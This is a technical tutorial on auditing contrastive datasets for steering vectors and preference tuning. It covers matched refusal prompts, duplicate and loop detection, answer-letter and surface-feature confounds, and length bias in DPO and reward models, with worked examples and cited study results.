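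In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built sets of four matched prompts to separate two reasons for refusing. The model should refuse one prompt because it can't know the answer, and another because answering would be unsafe. Each has a control that the model should answer. With the template "How can I find the phone number for [target]?", the first prompt might name a fictional doctor and the second a real private citizen, while the controls might name a public library and a museum.

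The work had six stages. The team first designed 20 topic categories with templates, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote candidate pairs of refusal prompts. Four rounds of checks followed:

| Stage | What had to hold | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairs | – | 600 |
| Rules | Each prompt has its own clear reason for refusal; wording and length are similar | 475 |
| GPT-5 as judge | Both refusals are likely, the reasons are distinct, and the wording is natural | 384 |
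| Controls | Same opening and key terms, word overlap of at least 0.5, and an answerable question | 269 |
| Behaviour | Six models refuse both refusal prompts and answer both controls | 213 |

The judge marked 257 pairs "keep", 127 "revise" and 91 "drop", and the first two groups moved on to the next stage. People later reviewed a sample of 75 finished sets, and their verdicts agreed closely with the automatic checks.

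The last stage shows why a developer should run the prompts on the models. There, 56 of the 269 sets (21%) failed with at least one model, even though automatic checks had already judged that the refusal prompts would probably lead to refusals and the controls to answers. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which pairs harmful requests with harmless versions, uses a second model to predict whether a mainstream assistant would refuse each one. This takes less work than a behavioural test, but it is still a prediction. The behavioural test also has a drawback, because it keeps only cases clear enough for all six models. Three of the six were retrained versions of the other three, so they are not six independent tests.

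The finished data gave two refusal directions, one for missing knowledge and one for safety. At the layer where they were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. Since a question about a fictional doctor isn't harmful, this overlap can't come from harmfulness alone. The two kinds of refusal still differ, however. A classifier trained on safety refusals was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. A developer who mixes "I don't know" and "I won't help with that" on the positive side of the pairs gets a vector that blends the two.

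### Loops and near-duplicates

Repetition within a reply usually means that the model got stuck and wrote the same words over and over. A simple measure is the share of word sequences that repeat earlier ones:

$$R_n = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct sequences of } n \text{ words}}{\text{all sequences of } n \text{ words}}$$

A reply that repeats "Your argument is clear" five times has 20 words and 17 four-word sequences, of which only 4 are distinct, so its $R_4$ is 0.76. The flattering essay reply has 15 four-word sequences, all distinct, so its $R_4$ is 0. A developer could start by flagging replies above 0.2 and reading them before removing any, since poems and lists can repeat phrases for good reason. As with refusals, the developer should remove the whole pair if either reply is faulty.

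Loops distort the steering vector more when each side's mean is taken over all tokens rather than over replies, because a loop of 1,000 tokens then counts as much as ten normal replies of 100 tokens. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, computes its difference of means over all tokens.

Repetition across the dataset is harder to notice because each reply looks fine by itself. Copies add to the number of pairs without adding information. If item $j$ occurs $m_j$ times among $N$ pairs, the noise in the average is what one would expect from

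$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N^2}{\sum_j m_j^2}$$

independent pairs. Five copies each of 100 items make 500 pairs that are worth 100. Uneven copying is much worse: 300 different pairs plus 200 copies of another are worth only about 6, because one item supplies 40% of the average. Deleting the surplus copies leaves 301 pairs that are worth 301. Near-copies do less harm than exact ones, but they act in the same direction. The common recipe for persona vectors gets its 1,000 answers per side from 20 questions, so as a sample of topics it is closer to 20 than to 1,000.

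A stock opening on one side is also a confound, for example if 40% of flattering replies start with "What a wonderful essay". A few lines of code can count how often each four-word opening appears on each side. Any opening that accounts for more than about 5% of one side is worth checking, and the same list will show many of the refusals.

In the word-guessing data of Wang and colleagues, where each side is a list of clues, four filters run in a fixed order and cut 500 candidates for each pair of words to about 130:

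1. Rules remove lists that contain the answer, a variant or a near-synonym, as well as empty clues such as "thing" and lists of unequal length.
2. GPT-4o answers six yes-or-no questions, for instance whether the shared clues fit both words, and rejects a pair that fails any of them.
3. A classifier must be able to tell the two sides apart from the model's activations, with an AUC of at least 0.70.
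4. The last filter merges pairs whose positive lists overlap by more than 0.85.

The best overlap threshold depends on the length of the texts and on the overlap formula. These lists have six to eight clues. Two seven-clue lists that differ in one clue share 6 of 7 words, or 0.86, so a threshold of 0.85 would merge them. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.75, because they share 6 of 8 distinct words, so the same threshold would keep both. With Jaccard similarity, it would catch only identical lists and lists that differ by one added clue. The filter also ignores the negative lists, so one negative list could recur many times.

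A repetition check on full replies should compare only replies from different pairs, because high overlap between the two sides of a pair is a sign of good matching.

### Templates that permit incoherent text

Broken text on only one side of the pairs becomes part of the contrast, which can happen when a prompt template allows poor text on that side only. Broken text that is equally common on both sides mostly shortens the steering vector.

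AxBench covers hundreds of concepts, such as "references to rental services". It generates positive examples by prompting GPT-4o-mini to answer an instruction while working in the concept, "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". An explanation of natural selection may therefore have a remark about renting equipment in the middle.

The template for negative examples asks for a natural answer that avoids the concept "regardless of coherence", so the instructions allow both sides to be incoherent. But a biology lesson can easily avoid mentioning rental services, so the negative answer need not be strained. This leaves a forced digression in the positive answer as a confound, which a vector may learn along with the concept.

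The original AxBench training data didn't use the negative template. Wu and colleagues generated the negative replies with the model they planned to steer, using different prompts and no special instructions. The positive and negative replies therefore differed in which model wrote them as well as in coherence. They also differed in genre, because the positive prompts matched the concept's genre while the negative prompts were always 70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics. For a programming concept, the vector would partly represent code in general.

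On this data, the difference of means detected concepts very well, with an average AUC of 0.94, but steered poorly, with an average score of 0.24 out of 2. Confounds could explain part of that gap, since a difference in writer helps a detector whenever the test data has it too. They can't explain all of it, because a vector that the team trained directly for both tasks on the same examples scored 0.54 on steering.

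In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed several of these confounds by having DeepSeek-V3.2 write both replies to the same instruction. They used the two AxBench templates and made 72 pairs per concept, so the forced digression remains. They found that stronger steering towards a concept generally came with more side effects, including less fluent and less relevant text. A digression component in the vector would produce these effects, but strong steering along almost any direction also degrades text. Comparing vectors from the current template with vectors from a stricter one would separate the two explanations.

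The usual AxBench scores wouldn't reliably filter out the digressions. Using three separate prompts, a judge rates whether the concept is present, whether the reply is on the instruction's topic, and how fluent it is. The first two ratings disregard logical coherence. The fluency rating penalises repetition but ignores coherence with the wider context. A fluent biology lesson with a pointless sentence about rental equipment could therefore get full marks on all three.

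Requiring coherent text on both sides fixes the problem if the developer chooses instructions that suit the concept. If the concept has to be forced into the positive reply, the negative reply can contain a forced digression on another topic, such as gardening when the concept is rental services. Wu and colleagues wrote a similar template, which inserts a related word in a different sense, but they used it only for test data.

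## Auditing labels, positions and wording for confounds

Even if the pairs contain no refusals, loops or broken text, they can have confounds that appear only in counts over the whole dataset, such as which letter marks the positive answer more often or how often each side contains "no".

### Answer letters in two-option questions

Two-option questions should be the easiest data to balance, and in 2024 Tan and colleagues tested whether balancing them is enough. They used two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and 40 datasets, most of them from Perez and colleagues' model-written questions. A typical question quotes a statement about working in secret and asks whether the model would say it, with the choices "(A): No" and "(B): Yes". The team randomised the letters and also made "Yes" and "No" the positive answer equally often.

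For each test question, Tan and colleagues added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the score gap, which is the model's raw score for the positive letter minus its raw score for the negative one. Steerability is the slope of the best-fit line through these seven values. If the score gap rises steadily from −1 to 2 over that range, the slope is 1. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the target behaviour, which they call anti-steerability.

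The slope varied widely between questions in every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the questions had a negative slope. Part of this variation followed the labels. Steering generally worked better when the positive answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". The answer's letter also affected steering, but the better letter differed between datasets. It was (B) on questions about accepting a neutral change of goals and (A) on one set of questions about the model's self-awareness. Tan and colleagues called this dependence on labels steerability bias. The labels explained a large share of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others, so other biases of the same kind may exist.

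### Why balanced letters were not enough

Balancing the answer letters cancels a letter bias only on average, so steering can still fail on individual questions. Suppose each unit of steering shifts the score gap by 0.5 towards the positive answer and by 0.8 towards (B). The slope is then 1.3 on questions where (B) is the positive answer and −0.3 where (A) is. The average slope over a balanced test set is 0.5, which could be mistaken for moderate success even though steering shifts half the questions away from the positive answer.

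A steering vector can still push towards (B) even if it comes from balanced data. The letters cancel in the difference of means only if they contribute equally in both arrangements. If (B) exceeds (A) by 6 units along some letter direction when (B) is the positive answer, but by only 4 when (A) is, the average difference is (6 − 4)/2, or 1 unit towards (B). Even a vector with no letter component can have uneven effects, because the model's sensitivity to it varies between prompts. Tan and colleagues didn't establish the mechanism, but they pointed out that the usual correction for a model's preference for one letter can't help, because it adjusts the scores and not how much steering changes them.

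Later work suggests that a steering vector's effect depends on which answer the model preferred before steering. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) computed a difference of means between correct and wrong answers and added it to Gemma 3 4B on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong. If a model leans towards (B) in some dataset, the positive answer has an advantage before steering whenever it is labelled (B), and this mechanism would produce the split that Tan and colleagues observed. That link is a conjecture, because Yu and colleagues averaged the model's preferences over different option orders, which cancels such a lean.

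The same preference can shape the vector itself. Yu and colleagues computed a correct-minus-wrong vector from 80 questions on which the model preferred the correct answer, and another from 80 on which it preferred the wrong one. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection. A projection fitted to these data may exaggerate the opposition, but the vectors evidently had a large component for whichever answer the model preferred. A developer can check for this confound by recording the unsteered model's choice on every question and counting how often it chose the positive answer. If the share is 90%, the dataset needs more questions on which the model prefers the negative answer.

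When each answer keeps the same letter throughout the data, a vector's effect can depend more on the letters than on what the answers mean. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) took a vector built from questions about social norms with answers labelled A, B and C, then assigned the letters to different answers and applied the same vector. The scores followed the old letters more than the meaning of the answers. Tests with X/Y/Z, 1/2/3 and reordered rows showed that the effect depended on an identifier's place in its series, not on the row where it appeared. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length kept 96.3% of this effect, so a small part of a vector can produce most of a measured gain.

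Changing the prompt format doesn't solve the problem either. Braun and colleagues found that all seven of their formats helped on average but often had the opposite effect on individual samples. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of its prompts remained resistant at ordinary steering strengths. It calls these prompts anti-steerable too, although the scores it describes hardly move rather than reverse. A multiplier of 8 almost always moved the scores, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

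A developer can reduce the letter problem by including every question twice, once with the options in each order. This balances the letters within each question, and comparing the two slopes shows whether the effect follows the meaning or the letter. Yes/No questions have four arrangements, which are best averaged separately. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists three remedies for a related confound in vectors meant to repair reasoning: balancing the answer classes, projecting out the label directions and swapping the labels in a template. Free-text tests are also necessary, since Gao and colleagues found that multiple-choice and open-ended tests can lead to different conclusions. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) also measured steerability by option scores, so the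 same caution applies to the link they report between well-separated activations and steerability for 38 multiple-choice datasets.

The shuffling should happen in code, after a model has written the questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write four-option questions. Llama models often put the correct answer at A, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and Gemini models tended towards B and C. Almost every model underused D. Telling the models to balance the positions worked well for larger models and those trained to reason, but less well for small ones. Removing the letters put more of the correct answers first. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering with a difference-of-means vector for position moved the correct answer from A to B in over 22% of the selected questions.

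### A classifier that sees only the surface

Free-text replies have no answer letters, but their wording can reveal the label just as reliably. A developer can test for this by training a simple classifier on superficial features of the replies, without the prompts, and checking whether it can separate the two sides. If the features are unrelated to the target behaviour, any success points to a confound.

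Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ran this audit on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Its current version has 790 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The classifier uses six features of an answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negation words it contains, from a list of 14
- how often it hedges, with words such as "may" or "often"
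- its number of words
- its average word length
- its type–token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the number of all words

Logistic regression scores each answer with a weighted sum of its features. The classifier was right on 68.9% of answers outside its training data. Its AUC was 0.715, meaning a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one 71.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The web version of *Judging by the Cover* notes that this accuracy is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a public TruthfulQA leaderboard. The two figures measure different things, because the models answer questions that the classifier never sees.

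Negation is the main cue. It opens 25% of correct answers and 6% of incorrect ones. The word "no" occurs in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The AUC falls to 0.592 without the two negation features, to 0.674 without the three features for length and word variety, and only to 0.707 without the hedging feature.

Removing one feature at a time can be misleading. Without the feature for opening negations, the AUC is still 0.714, because the count of negation words contains most of the same information. A developer should therefore remove related features together.

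### Keeping pairs together and finding the chance level

Namjoo and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, or folds, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every fold. They kept both answers to a question in the same fold.

Splitting a pair between training and test data can hide a leak. Suppose the candid reply about school uniforms is in the training data and the flattering reply is in the test data. A classifier that uses individual words as features may learn that "uniforms" indicates candour and then misclassify the flattering reply. Across many matched pairs, such mistakes can pull the AUC down, even below 0.5. If a prompt has ten nearly identical flattering replies, splitting them can instead inflate the AUC, because the classifier is tested on near-copies of replies it memorised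 in training. Putting all replies to a prompt in one fold prevents both errors. The risk is small with only six general features, but it grows as the developer adds more specific ones.

The team estimated the AUC expected by chance by randomly swapping the labels within pairs and refitting the classifier each time, 10,000 times in all. The average AUC was 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so 0.715 is far above what chance would produce. AUC varies more by chance in small datasets. For RTE, a benchmark with 277 texts, the standard deviation was 0.046. A steering dataset of 128 pairs has about as many texts, so an AUC of up to roughly 0.59 could be due to chance.

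### Leaks in other benchmarks

Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Texts | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 20,000 | 0.944 | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 20,000 | 0.742 | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,580 | 0.689 | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | 6,692 | 0.622 | 0.641 |
| SNLI | 6,607 | 0.558 | 0.591 |
| MultiRC | 4,848 | 0.605 | 0.588 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 1,908 | 0.727 | 0.580 |
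| FEVER | 13,332 | 0.548 | 0.578 |
| ANLI | 2,132 | 0.530 | 0.559 |
| VitaminC | 54,012 | 0.583 | 0.550 |
| OpenBookQA | 2,000 | 0.750 | 0.542 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 0.618 | 0.525 |
| PIQA | 3,676 | 0.502 | 0.509 |
| RTE | 277 | 0.487 | 0.500 |

The two worst leaks are in HaluEval QA and MedHallu, which pair a reference answer with a false answer written by a language model, so the two answers have different writers. In HaluEval QA, length accounts for nearly all of the leak. In MedHallu, word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710, and the other features add a good deal to that.

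Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is larger than the other. OpenBookQA has three wrong options for every right one, so a classifier that calls every option wrong is 75% accurate. The AUC on this dataset is 0.542, close to the chance level of 0.5, so the features barely distinguish right options from wrong ones.

Leaks also spread when developers reuse data. HaluBench, another benchmark, includes 10,000 examples copied from HaluEval QA, and the audit gives an AUC of 0.971 on those examples. Anyone who assembles contrastive pairs from public datasets should therefore audit each source separately.

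### Removing the pairs responsible

Namjoo and colleagues also propose a repair, Audit-Prune, which removes the pairs that contribute most to a leak. It gives each pair $i$ a score:

$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\cdot\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

Here $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight on feature $f$. The gap $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the feature's value in the correct answer minus its value in the incorrect one, measured in standard deviations. $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average gap over the dataset. The last factor is 1 if the pair's gap has the same sign as the average gap and 0 otherwise. A pair therefore scores high if it follows the dataset's trend on features that the classifier weights heavily.

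Take an invented pair for the question "Does thunder turn milk sour?" The correct answer is "No, thunder does not turn milk sour" and the incorrect one is "Thunder turns milk sour within a few hours". With invented weights and standard deviations, the score is:

| Feature | Correct | Incorrect | Standard deviation | Gap | Sign of average gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
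| Opens with negation | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | + | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Negation words | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | + | 0.8 | 3.20 |
| Hedging | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | + | 0.2 | 0 |
| Words | 7 | 8 | 4 | −0.25 | + | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average word length | 4.0 | 4.375 | 0.75 | −0.5 | − | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Type–token ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | + | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | | | **3.60** |

Nearly all of the score comes from the negation words. Word count adds nothing, because correct answers in this dataset are longer on average and this pair's correct answer is shorter. If only the incorrect answer contained negations, both negation features would add nothing, and the pair would probably stay in the dataset, where it would counteract the leak.

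The procedure then has two loops:

1. Fit the classifier on the pairs that remain and measure the AUC by grouped cross-validation.
2. If the AUC is above a chosen threshold, score every pair and remove the one with the highest score. Return to step 1.
3. Once the AUC is at or below the threshold, go through the removed pairs in order of their ID numbers. Put back each pair that keeps the AUC at or below the threshold.
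4. Repeat step 3 until a full pass puts nothing back.

Refitting after each removal matters because the most useful cue changes as the set shrinks. A simpler version that scored the pairs once and removed them in that order never got the AUC below 0.583. The second loop restores pairs that looked harmful early on but do no harm in the final set.

With a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that the second loop had put back. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528 and the accuracy from 68.9% to 52.2%. Audit-Prune kept 598 pairs at a threshold of 0.60 and 401 at 0.51. It doesn't always find the largest possible set. It kept 536 pairs at a threshold of 0.56 but only 497 at 0.57, even though those 536 pairs also meet the looser limit.

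### A test with the cues reversed

The figure of 0.528 is somewhat optimistic because the same pairs and features guided the pruning. Namjoo and colleagues therefore had a language model write 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answers are longer, contain hedges and open with a negation, while the true ones are short, plain statements. They then trained linear classifiers on either the full or the pruned TruthfulQA to recognise true answers from the internal representations of nine models.

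For Llama 3.2 3B, pruning raised accuracy on the reversed pairs from 26.7% to 45.0%, whereas a random selection of 476 pairs gave 24.2%. For SmolLM2 1.7B, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 63.4%. The gain was statistically significant for five of the nine models. Accuracy on 131 ordinary factual pairs did not change significantly for any of the nine. Pruning removed much, but not all, of the dependence on surface cues, since Llama's classifier still did worse than guessing on the reversed pairs.

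A linear classifier trained on a model's representations learns a direction, much as a difference of means does. The direction learned from the study's full dataset partly encoded negation and other surface cues, so steering vectors computed from the same pairs would probably encode them too.

### Comparison with AFLite

AFLite is an older filter that needs no list of features. Namjoo and colleagues adapted it to pairs by converting each answer into a fixed numerical representation with a separate language model. They trained 64 logistic classifiers on random halves of the pairs and tested each on the other half. They then removed the ten pairs that the classifiers predicted best and repeated the procedure.

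At equal dataset sizes, AFLite left more of the surface leak, as measured by the six-feature AUC:

| Pairs kept | Audit-Prune | AFLite | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 0.519 | 0.586 | 0.710 |
| 476 | 0.528 | 0.603 | 0.715 |
| 536 | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.716 |
| 588 | 0.580 | 0.640 | 0.713 |

The comparison favours Audit-Prune, which directly minimises the quantity in the table. Features that neither method had used would give a fairer test.

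A more serious drawback for steering data is that AFLite could discard the pairs with the clearest flattery first, leaving a weak contrast. Its classifiers use numerical representations that capture meaning as well as style, so they could easily recognise flattery. Audit-Prune avoids this problem as long as none of its features measures the target behaviour.

### Missed cues and legitimate ones

A low AUC rules out only the cues on the list. The six features don't cover exclamation marks, bullet points or first-person phrases, any of which could separate flattering from candid replies. They are also computed from the reply alone, so they miss cues that depend on both prompt and reply, such as one side repeating the user's words. Namjoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters reached 83% on TruthfulQA from the answer options alone. Some of that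 accuracy may come from factual knowledge, but the result suggests that six features don't capture everything in the answers.

Longer feature lists make overfitting more likely. With 200 features and 128 pairs, a classifier can fit chance patterns in the sample, and Audit-Prune may then remove good pairs to eliminate a leak that doesn't exist.

Pruning also discards data. Cutting 790 pairs to 476 would raise the random noise in a difference of means by about 29%. The losses were also uneven across topics. Pruning left TruthfulQA with 1 of its 10 pairs on politics and 6 of 22 on superstitions, but all 11 in a category about location.

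A cue may also be part of the target behavior. The natural reply to a question about a misconception is often "no", so some of the negation in TruthfulQA comes from the task itself. In candid feedback, "I can't tell which side you are on" contains a negation because it reports a fault. Pruning pairs until negation no longer separated the sides would remove much of the direct criticism. One of the steering datasets listed on *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, from the same research group, has 994 pairs that contrast concise with verbose replies. Because length is the target there, word count should separate the sides almost perfectly, and a developer would leave it out of the audit.

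### Auditing steering pairs

Namjoo and colleagues audited evaluation sets and didn't compute steering vectors, so whether pruning improves steering is untested. *SV-Detect* (2026), which uses steering vectors to recognise AI-generated text, provides more direct evidence that surface cues matter for such vectors. Surface patterns alone gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.82 on one dataset and 0.88 to 0.91 on another. The full method raised the AUC by 0.13 to 0.24 on the first and 0.09 to 0.12 on the second. The patterns with the greatest weight also overlapped substantially with the words the vectors favoured.

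For the essay data, the developer should divide the features into those that flattery may legitimately change, such as words of praise, and those it shouldn't, such as word count, bullet points and stock openings. The audit uses only the second group and keeps all replies to a prompt in the same fold. A high AUC is a reason to check the classifier's weights and each feature's average on both sides. No study has established a pass mark for steering data, so the chance level from swapped labels is the best available reference.

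An audit of single replies can miss a cue that is small but consistent within pairs. Suppose every flattering reply is 3 words shorter than its partner, while reply length varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 50 words. Word count gives an AUC of about 0.52 on single replies, but the shorter reply in every pair is the flattering one. This matters little for a difference of means, because the gap is small. But preference tuning learns from comparisons within pairs, where the gap predicts every label.

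A second audit should therefore train the classifier on the differences between the two replies. For each pair, the developer subtracts one reply's features from the other's in a random order, then trains the classifier to predict which reply came first in the subtraction. If there is no surface confound, the classifier should be right about half the time.

Rewriting is often a better repair than pruning for steering data. Namjoo and colleagues preferred pruning because someone would have to verify the truth of every rewritten answer. A steering developer can usually generate a new reply with little effort, instructing the model to match the other reply in the pair on the leaking feature, and then check it for the target behaviour as before. If the leaking feature is negation and the target behaviour doesn't require it, the developer can also add pairs in which the negation is in the opposite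 reply. Either way, the developer has to rerun the audit on the repaired data, since an instruction to avoid one cue can easily introduce another.

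## Finding and correcting length bias

Word count is one of the six features in the surface audit, but length needs closer attention than the others because the responses in almost every free-text pair differ in length, people tend to prefer longer answers, and DPO sums its score over tokens.

### Measuring the length gap

For each pair, the developer subtracts the length of the negative side from that of the positive side, then looks at the average difference and at how often the positive side is longer. Datasets with the same average difference can have very different shares of pairs in which the positive side is longer. If the positive side is 10 words longer in each of 100 pairs, the average difference is 10 words and the share is 100%. If it is 100 words longer in 10 pairs and the other 90 have sides of equal length, the average is still 10 words, but the share is 10%. The average matters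 more for a difference of means, and the share matters more for preference tuning. In a set of 128 pairs with no real imbalance, chance alone can put the share anywhere between about 41% and 59%.

A difference of two or three words rarely matters, so it helps to count only the pairs whose lengths differ by some minimum ratio. In the essay pair the ratio is 28 to 18, or 1.56. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, set the minimum at 1.5 when they analysed MultiPref, a public preference dataset that records who made each judgment. Without ties, it has 30,847 judgments by 227 people on 10,461 pairs of answers. In 58.7% of the judgments, one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and the longer one won 73% of those. The paper also gives the odds for other minimum ratios, which convert to these win rates:

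| Minimum length ratio | Share of judgments | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 73% | 71% |
| 1.5 | 58.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 40% | 74% |
| 3 | 21% | 74% |

The win rate barely rises with the length ratio. People seem to favour the answer that is clearly longer, but how much longer it is seems to matter little. Some of the longer answers must also win because they are better, so 73% overstates the bias.

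For a reward model, the most useful check is to report accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen reply is longer and pairs where it is shorter. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) does this with a version of HH-RLHF in which the chosen reply is longer in 58% of test pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B was right in 80.7% of the pairs with a longer chosen reply and 56.9% of those with a shorter one. For Gemma 2 9B the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the second of which is below chance. The overall accuracies, 70.1% and 66.4%, don't show this gap. A rule that always picked the longer reply would score 100% on the first group, 0% on the second and about 58% overall.

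### How DPO amplifies a modest imbalance

Ferrara and colleagues trained two models on the MultiPref judgments with ordinary DPO. Qwen2.5 0.5B's answers grew by 96 tokens, from 289 in the reference model to 385, and Llama 3.1 8B's grew by 68. The researchers cut off every answer at 512 tokens, so the true increases may be larger.

Part of the explanation is that DPO's score for a reply is a sum over its tokens, which Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, write out as

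$$\beta\, g(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. A small change that recurs at every token therefore counts for more in a longer reply. Suppose the reference model has a 1 in 300 chance of stopping after each token, and training lowers this to 1 in 400. The average reply grows from 300 tokens to 400. The log-probability of a 400-token reply rises by about 0.05, while that of a 250-token reply falls by about 0.08. If the longer reply is the chosen one, the loss falls, although the model has learned nothing except to stop later. Pairs with a shorter chosen reply push the other way, but when the longer reply wins 73% of the time they are outnumbered.

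The other part is $\beta$. If an attribute adds $c$ to the reward, the ideal tuned model's odds of producing that attribute are $e^{c/\beta}$ times the original model's. A win rate of 73%, or odds of 2.7 to 1, corresponds to $c = 0.99$. At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the multiplier is $e^{9.9}$, or about 20,000. Real training moves the odds in that direction but stops long before they increase that much. Ferrara and colleagues measured the effect more cleanly with a signature at the end of each answer. They simulated annotators biased towards names associated with women, so that such a name won about 72% of comparisons between otherwise identical answers. After 1,000 steps of DPO, the model's probability of signing with such a name had risen from 50% to 96%.

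The tuned model can also go far beyond anything in its training pairs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. The chosen replies had three headings and the rejected ones had two. After DPO, the model wrote 81.1 headings per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. When both replies had three headings, it wrote 6.1. The experiment tested formatting, but length could plausibly grow in the same way, so moderate lengths in the data may not keep the output moderate.

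### Early corrections

Length bias became a research topic of its own around 2023. According to Zhao and colleagues, Singhal and co-workers showed in 2023 that reward models usually favour longer responses, and proposed subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token. Shen and co-workers separated length from quality inside the reward model. In 2024, a method called ODIN did this with two outputs, one for length and one for quality. The developer discards the length output before using the model.

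Work on DPO itself followed in 2024. Park and co-workers added a length term to the loss, in a method now known as R-DPO. SamPO, by Lu and co-workers, samples tokens from the longer reply so that both replies contribute the same number of terms to the sum over tokens.

### Balancing lengths in the data

The simplest remedy is to keep only pairs whose replies are similar in length, but this discards a lot of data. In MultiPref, a maximum length ratio of 1.5 would keep about 41% of the judgments, and a maximum of 1.25 only 27%. Rewriting one reply to match the other's length avoids this loss, as it does for other surface cues.

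Another option is to balance the directions, so that the chosen reply is longer about as often as it is shorter. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, did this for small reward models that they used to pick training pairs. If the chosen reply is at least as long as the rejected one in a share $f$ of the data, they sample such pairs with the share

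$$\hat f = \frac{e^{f/\tau}}{e^{f/\tau} + e^{(1-f)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the balancing. With $f = 0.7$ and $\tau = 1$, the share falls to 60%. A larger $\tau$ brings it closer to 50%, but a small one does the opposite of what the developer wants: at $\tau = 0.2$ the share rises to 88%.

Even if the chosen reply is longer in only half the pairs, chosen replies can still be longer on average. If half of them are 200 words longer than their partners and the other half are 20 words shorter, the chosen side is 90 words longer on average. Balancing the whole distribution of length gaps is better, for example by matching each pair that has a gap of about +50 words with one that has a gap of about −50. Moya and colleagues showed that preference tuning can still learn a length preference if the gap varies with the target, so keeping lengths similar within each pair is safer.

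### Correcting the reward model

Zhang and colleagues also put a length penalty into the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \rho\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the model's score and $\rho$ is the penalty per token. They subtract the same penalty again when they use the scores. This is a weakness in principle, because a sufficiently flexible model could learn to add $\rho$ for every token and cancel the penalty exactly. The model evidently didn't cancel it completely in practice, since their results got worse without the penalty. The results also got worse when $\rho$ was very large.

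A constant penalty per token is right only if the bias grows linearly with length. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model, then a small network to predict the model's scores from length alone. The predicted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly, much as the win rate in MultiPref levels off. A constant penalty strong enough for short replies would therefore be too strong for long ones.

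To remove the bias, they went on training the reward model on the preference pairs while penalising any correlation between its scores and the curve. The two networks took turns, eight steps at a time, so that the curve kept up with whatever bias remained. The researchers then relabelled 8,000 pairs with each reward model and ran DPO on the new labels. For Qwen2.5 7B, the results were:

| Reward model | Accuracy, chosen longer | Accuracy, chosen shorter | Output tokens after DPO | Length-controlled win rate |
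|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model to the model before DPO, after a statistical adjustment for length. The fitted curve had the highest win rate, and the older methods barely helped. The fitted curve also had the highest win rate with Gemma 2 9B, though by a smaller margin (59.5% against 57.4% for the uncorrected model).

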